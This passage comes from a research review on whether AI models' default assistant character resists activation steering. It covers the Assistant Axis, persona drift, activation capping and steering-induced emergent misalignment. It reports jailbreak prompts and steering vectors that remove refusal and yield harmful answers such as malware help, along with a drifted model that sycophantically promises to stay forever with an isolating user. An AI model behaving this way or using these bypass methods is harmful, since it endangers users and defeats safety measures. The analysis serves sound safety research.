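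The other party in the conversation also matters. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, each moved towards the region where its partner usually ended up, and some moved much further than others. Claude Haiku had a strong influence on its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. In Reani and colleagues' study, the other party was a script of someone asking for help, the kind of partner most likely to make a model act like a helpful assistant. A user who enjoyed the sarcasm and replied sarcastically might have kept it going.

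An experimenter could test this by using a steering vector to push two copies of a model towards a trait for a few turns of conversation with each other, then removing the vector and letting them continue. The experimenter would then repeat the test with an ordinary user's questions in place of the second copy. If the model's character reasserts itself, both conversations should return to the way the model normally answers. If the context determines the behaviour, only the conversation with the user should return there, and the two copies should end up wherever such pairs usually go or keep the trait they had begun to reinforce.

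## Whether character traits resist steering

The clearest evidence that networks resist interventions comes from experiments that didn't test character. McGrath and colleagues used facts about athletes, and Ahmad and colleagues used true and false statements. McKenzie and colleagues filtered out abstract latents, so ESR shows only how a model reacts when its answer goes off topic. The overlay view is about traits such as patience, honesty or sarcasm. Several groups have steered such traits, though usually to control them and not to measure resistance.

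### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues compared the default assistant with 275 other characters, such as gamer, lawyer, oracle and hive, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used five system prompts for each character. Under every prompt, each model answered the same 240 questions used to record its baseline. A judging model decided whether each answer played the character fully, partly or not at all. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers that didn't play the character at all, then averaged the middle-layer residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers to get a vector for each character.

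They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma, eight in Qwen and nineteen in Llama. The first direction ordered the characters almost identically in all three models, with bards, ghosts and tricksters towards one end and reviewers, evaluators and consultants towards the other. The models' default answers lay almost at the consultants' end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme characters. On the next nine directions, the default was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer edge.

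The Assistant Axis itself comes from a subtraction:

axis = (average activation on default answers) − (average of the vectors for fully played characters)

Lu and colleagues computed this direction by subtraction at every layer. It is close to the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They recommend subtraction for other models because the first principal component, the direction along which characters vary most, may not always separate the assistant from the rest.

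Much of this structure seems to exist before assistant training. Lu and colleagues ran the role-play answers through the pretrained version of Gemma 2 27B and compared the results with those from the assistant-trained version. The first three directions matched closely (cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83), and each character's vectors in the two versions had a cosine above 0.99. Both versions processed the same text, which probably explains part of the match.

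Lu and colleagues' steering test is more convincing. They took the axis from assistant-trained models and added it to pretrained ones, which continued openings such as "My job is to". Adding the axis made the continuations describe therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. Pretrained models therefore already associate the axis with helpful people, and later training seems to have added that the helper is an AI. This agrees with Marks and colleagues' account, in which post-training selects a character that pretraining had made available.

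### Pushing a model off its default

Lu and colleagues tested steering away from the assistant end of the axis with 50 roles that models usually play while still identifying as an AI. Told to be a debugger, an unsteered Qwen still gives its name as Qwen, but the steered model introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Steering made answers like this more common in all three models. Llama took on new identities most readily, and Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

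These results show that steering can change the default character, but they don't measure how strongly that character resists. The baseline character might have actively resisted, slowing the change without preventing it.

Prompts can also change a model's character substantially. Lu and colleagues used jailbreak prompts that tell a model to become a character who would help with something harmful. These prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the jailbreak. Steering towards the assistant character reduced harmful answers considerably, often because the model offered a harmless version of the help instead.

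### Drift without a vector

The same axis can track an unsteered model through a conversation. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play users who wanted help with code or writing, talked about emotional troubles, or discussed the nature of AI. For each topic they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the default on code and writing. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations they drifted well away from it, whichever model played the user. In one case, Qwen promised to be with a user forever while the user was withdrawing from other people.

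The steadiness on coding may not last. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organisations on long, multi-step programming sessions and found substantial drift in some. A few drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compressing the earlier context didn't reliably reset the drift, but a single anchoring message largely restored the assistant's manner.

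Drift is a difficulty for the overlay view because the default character stops showing even though there is no vector to remove. If the conversation counts as covering the character, as a vector does, then so does anything else that changes a model's behaviour, and no result could count against the claim that the character remains underneath. Since nobody intervened on Qwen's activations, the companion who promises to stay forever belongs to its baseline as much as the assistant does.

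The best evidence that a model returns to its baseline character comes from a conversation in which a jailbreak made Qwen an insider-trading broker. Its activations began far from the assistant end of the axis, but moved back into the assistant's range when the user asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused half the time, though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests. Lu and colleagues say this demonstrates an "Assistant attractor".

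An attractor in the strict sense is a state that a system returns to without outside influence, but here the user's questions caused much of the movement. Requests for explanations moved Qwen towards the assistant, and a question about the broker's background moved it away again. Across all the conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but barely predicted the change since the previous reply (0.10). Lu and colleagues take this to mean that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. However, their regressions used only the messages, so they can't show how much the earlier position adds. A better test would put the model in the broker's role and then send it messages that favour no character, such as "go on". Ko and Geiping's self-debates come closest to this test, and in them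 the late replies moved away from the early ones.

A second reply is that character includes how someone reacts to circumstances. A patient person can lose patience, and an assistant trained to please may agree too readily with a distressed user. Lu and colleagues blame sycophancy when Qwen encourages a user who believes Qwen is becoming conscious. If so, the drifted replies come from the same character, with a flaw that only some conversations expose. One objection is that the activations moved towards those of a model playing other characters. But some of that movement may come from the subject matter, because Lu and colleagues built the axis from answers to general questions, and an emotional conversation adds other content to the activations.

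### A floor along the axis

Lu and colleagues also found a way to stop the drift, which they call activation capping. It changes the activation h at a chosen layer only when h falls too low along the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is how far the activation extends along it, and τ is the floor, the lowest value allowed. If τ is 5 and the activation extends 7 along the axis, the difference is 2, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the activation extends only 2, the difference is −3, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds 3 units of v to bring it back to 5. The floor was about the assistant's typical value and was applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence.

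Capping had a useful effect only when Lu and colleagues applied it to several layers at once. If later layers tended to restore the assistant on their own, they should have reinforced a correction made at one layer. They seem instead to have rebuilt the other character from the rest of the context, although a correction at one layer may have been too small. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves models to one region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers them to it", whereas the active overlay view supposes a strong tether.

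### Which traits move

In 2025, Chen and co-authors introduced a more specific tool, the persona vector, which represents a single trait. To compute one, an experimenter asks the model the same questions under instructions that call for the trait and under instructions that rule it out, then subtracts the average activation on the second set of answers from the average on the first. Adding the vector to the residual stream strengthens the trait, and measuring activations along it shows whether the trait is present.

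*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* applied this method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It scored each trait from 0 to 100, without steering and at the strongest steering setting. Traits that started at 70 or more and gained no more than 10 points counted as natural. Those that started lower and gained at least 10 counted as steerable, and the rest as intractable. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or collaborative, were natural in both models. The biggest gains were on traits far from the models' default behavior, led by hyperbolic and impolite in Qwen.

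The paper describes defaults as barely moving under steering, but this may be because they had little room to rise. The vectors pushed towards each trait, and a model that already scores 95 for patience can gain at most 5 points. Testing whether patience resists steering would require steering away from it, and the paper lists systematic sweeps of negative strengths among the controls it left out. The large gains for hyperbole and impoliteness are also hard to interpret, because these traits started near zero and had plenty of room to rise. The gains still count mildly against the active overlay view, according to which traits that clash with the default should be hard to bring out.

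The paper also reports steering 171 pairs of traits together in Qwen. In 40 pairs, all made up of two steerable traits, both traits ended up more than 20 points below what each had reached alone. When one trait was natural, the pair sometimes lost the steerable trait but never both, so the paper calls natural traits anchors. An overlay theorist could cite this as evidence that the default character resists steering. But only three of the 19 traits in this test were natural, and the experimenters were adding a vector to promote each one at the time.

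The best sign of resistance comes from evil, a trait the usual method couldn't extract. When told to be evil, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the answers needed to build the vector. The researchers instead built it from a version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral, then added it to the original. The average score for evil reached 62, with a spread of 44. If the spread is a standard deviation, it is close to the largest possible for that average (about 49), so most answers must have been either thoroughly evil or not evil at all.

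In some answers, the model began reasoning towards harmful content, noticed this and returned to its safety policy while the vector was still active. This resembles ESR, but with a trait as the target. It is also what OpenAI trained the model to do, which was to consult safety policies in its reasoning before answering. That habit could be part of a character or just a procedure. Applying McKenzie and colleagues' prefilling control to the harmful reasoning would show whether the model was reacting to the vector or to its own words. The paper doesn't count how often these reversals happened.

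### When one vector changes many kinds of behaviour

If the persona view is right, a vector that selects a different character should also bring along traits that nobody put into the vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed test. It tests whether a steering vector can reproduce, without changing the weights, the broad misbehaviour that Betley and co-authors found in models trained to write insecure code.

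The researchers fine-tuned each of six assistant-trained models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same coding requests and averaged the differences between their activations to get a vector. They added three times this vector to two to four neighbouring layers of the original model, only on the prompt's tokens and the first three steps of the answer. They tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300 requests). The table shows the percentage of answers that a judging model rated both harmful and coherent, with StrongREJECT first.

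| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 / 0.3 | 11.5 / 21.7 | 18.2 / 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 / 0.0 | 13.4 / 26.3 | 19.8 / 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 19.8 / 28.7 | 23.3 / 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 / 4.3 | 21.7 / 32.7 | 57.5 / 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 / 2.7 | 1.9 / 6.7 | 11.2 / 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 / 4.3 | 0.6 / 8.0 | 20.4 / 34.0 |

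The vector increased harmful behavior more than the fine-tuning it came from, perhaps because scaling it by three exaggerated the change from fine-tuning. In Qwen3.5-27B, it produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of request, from malware to financial advice. These answers contained less unrequested programming material than the fine-tuned model's, so the vector seems to have transferred the harmfulness more than the tendency to add such material.

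Refusing harmful requests is as central to the default assistant as any trait, yet brief steering was often enough to remove it. Many answers never recovered, though they could run for hundreds of tokens after the steering stopped. That is hard to reconcile with a character that actively resists. On the other hand, in five of the six models, most steered answers were not both harmful and coherent, and a separate test at various strengths found a fairly sharp threshold. With the vector on layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful and coherent answers was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 8.6% at 2, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. At 5, only four of the 313 answers were coherent, so the model hadn't gone back to refusing. The rates are also rather unstable. For what looks like the same configuration of Qwen3.5-27B on StrongREJECT, the paper gives 23.3% in one place and 33.6% in another.

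It is less clear whether the vector brought a whole character with it. Every test question was a harmful request, so the experiment measured one disposition across many topics. In Betley and co-authors' work, the striking answers came from open-ended questions about topics such as power, and their models could still refuse direct harmful requests. Cao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Korznikov and co-authors, who found that even random vectors can weaken refusal. A vector that only weakens refusal would produce the same table as one that selects a malicious character.

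Cao and colleagues' control only partly resolves this. Steering with a vector from fine-tuning on secure code produced no harmful answers, and nearly all the answers were coherent. But they didn't scale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have steered the model less strongly. A fairer control would match the lengths, and a fuller test would check whether the insecure-code vector also makes a model boast, or lie in response to harmless questions.

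*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shows that some vectors work within a character instead of replacing it. Adding a vector derived from the assistant's preferences between tasks changed the choices of all six personas a model played. On average, the chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 5% at one extreme of steering strength to about 95% at the other. With open-ended prompts, the same vector could make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian. The vector seems to strengthen whatever the current character is inclined to do, rather than bring out the assistant, as one might expect if the assistant's preferences lay beneath the other characters. This fits the persona view, though steering doesn't always exchange one persona for another.

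### A steered character and a trained one

If steering only masks a model's original character, telling the model to drop the act might bring that character back. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic and malevolent ones, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The paper produced each persona separately with a system prompt, a steering vector and fine-tuning. The fine-tuning began with about ten first-person statements of the character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". The model learned to prefer answers that a larger model had written in that character, then trained on 12,000 texts in which it described itself or talked with a copy of itself.

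Each version answered 500 prompts, first normally and then with one of eight added instructions to stop role-playing, such as a request for an answer "true to your real identity". A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had written each answer. System prompts were the least reliable, with models often going back to sounding like a generic assistant. The fine-tuned personas were the most robust on average. Steering was much more robust than prompting in Llama and Gemma, but did poorly in Qwen.

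In Llama and Gemma, asking for the model's real identity mostly produced more of the steered persona. The sum that Bigelow and colleagues proposed would predict this, because the instruction changes only the evidence in the context, while the vector is still added at every token. The result is harder to explain under the active overlay view, because a character that could reassert itself had been asked to do so. Qwen's poor score doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant came back. A judging model rated the fine-tuned Qwen's answers as more coherent than the steered Qwen's 94% of the time, so much of the steered text may have been too garbled to classify.

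The trained personas behaved as a baseline character would, although they were new. Maiya and colleagues also measured the models' preferences by repeatedly asking them to choose which of two traits to adopt, drawn from a list of about 150. Before training, the three models ranked the traits rather differently, with an average correlation of 0.44. After all three learned the same loving character, the correlation was 0.87. A model's baseline character isn't fixed, since two rounds of fine-tuning can replace it, even if it is hard to remove with a prompt.

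The text in the context still had some influence on these characters. In another test, the original model answered first and the fine-tuned model then replied to "Tell me more". Models that had been through only the first stage of fine-tuning sometimes followed the original model's reply and slipped back into the ordinary assistant's manner. This happened less often after the second stage, and the classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 to 0.95 in Llama and from 0.66 to 0.86 in Qwen. These results suggest that how firmly a model keeps its character depends on how it was trained.

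### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested whether later layers resist a trait because it conflicts with the assistant's character. To test this, an experimenter would have to compare traits that fit that character, traits that conflict with it and traits that do neither, in the same model before and after assistant training.

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) has come closest to testing this, by steering versions of OLMo 3 7B from several training stages on honesty. The pretrained version scored zero for steerability, possibly because it couldn't follow the test's instructions. In the branch trained for chat and safety, the score fell from 1.8 to 0.3 over the later stages, and the paper suggests that safety training adds filters that block changes of persona. But in the branch trained to reason, the score fell from 4.2 to 1.2 and then rose to 6.4. The effects were small throughout, and the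 paper didn't measure what the later layers did.

Gemma 2 27B would be a good model to use, because its pretrained and assistant-trained versions represent characters in directions similar enough that an experimenter could add the same vector to both. Lu and colleagues' list of 240 traits could supply the targets. Traits such as grounded and transparent lie towards the assistant end of the axis, dramatic and subversive lie towards the other end, and neutral traits would be those nearly perpendicular to it. Each trait should have one vector pushing towards it and another pushing away, because steering towards a trait that the model already shows fully can't increase it.

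Scaling every vector to the same fraction of the residual stream's norm, as Raj does, and adding it at the same layer may not make the vectors equally strong. Vectors of the same norm can affect the network by different amounts, and *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* found that a trait's expression rises with strength and then falls. The comparison therefore needs a range of strengths, and random vectors of the same norms as a control.

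The main measurement would be the share of each vector that later layers cancel. If C is the total change in what the later layers write, then

R = −(C · v) / (α |v|²)

An R of 0.3 means that later layers have removed 30% of the steering push, and a negative R means that they have amplified it. The experimenter should compute R while the steered and unsteered runs read identical text, so that differences in wording don't affect it. Because the vector can change into something else as it passes through the network, the experimenter should also have a model from outside the experiment rate how strongly the trait shows in the steered model's text.

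The relevant measure for character is how much assistant training widens the gap in R between opposing and fitting traits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R in the pretrained model is 0.12 for opposing traits and 0.10 for fitting ones, and that in the assistant-trained model it is 0.30 and 0.10. The gap grows from 0.02 to 0.20, so training has added 0.18 of opposition specific to the default character. If the gap were 0.20 in both models, the assistant persona couldn't have produced it, and the model would just counteract the opposing directions more strongly. The neutral traits would show whether a gap comes from extra opposition to opposing traits or extra help for fitting ones.

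Pretrained models don't naturally answer questions, so the pretrained and assistant-trained versions should both also be tested on continuing openings such as "I would describe myself as". A chat model's template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, may itself bring out the assistant character. *As a Language Model* (2026) separated the effect of the template from that of assistant training by running pretrained and assistant-trained models with and without the template, and the same four combinations would work here.

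A last condition would tell the model to play a character very unlike the assistant, such as HAL 9000, before steering it. Without this condition, it is hard to tell from the model's answers whether the active overlay view or the persona view is right, because under either view, training could make opposing traits harder to bring out.

| Measurement | Overlay view (active version) | Compensation view | Persona view |
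|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the push cancelled (R) | Higher for opposing traits, mainly after assistant training | Varies with the direction, about equally in both versions | No consistent gap between fitting and opposing traits |
| Strength needed to change the answers | Higher for opposing traits after training | Follows R, and training makes little difference | Higher for opposing traits after training, because the default starts with a larger lead |
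| The same tests while the model plays HAL | Resistance still favours the assistant's traits | About the same R as before | Resistance now favours HAL's traits |

The inert version of the overlay view has no column in the table, since it is compatible with every one of these results.

Measuring differences in how often models correct themselves in words would require a much larger sample. If steering away from the default produced recoveries at the 3.8% rate that McKenzie and colleagues saw, and other steering produced them at half that rate, an experimenter would need about 1,200 answers in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each condition would also need their prefilling control, because a model that drops its sarcasm just as often without the vector is reacting to the prefilled text.
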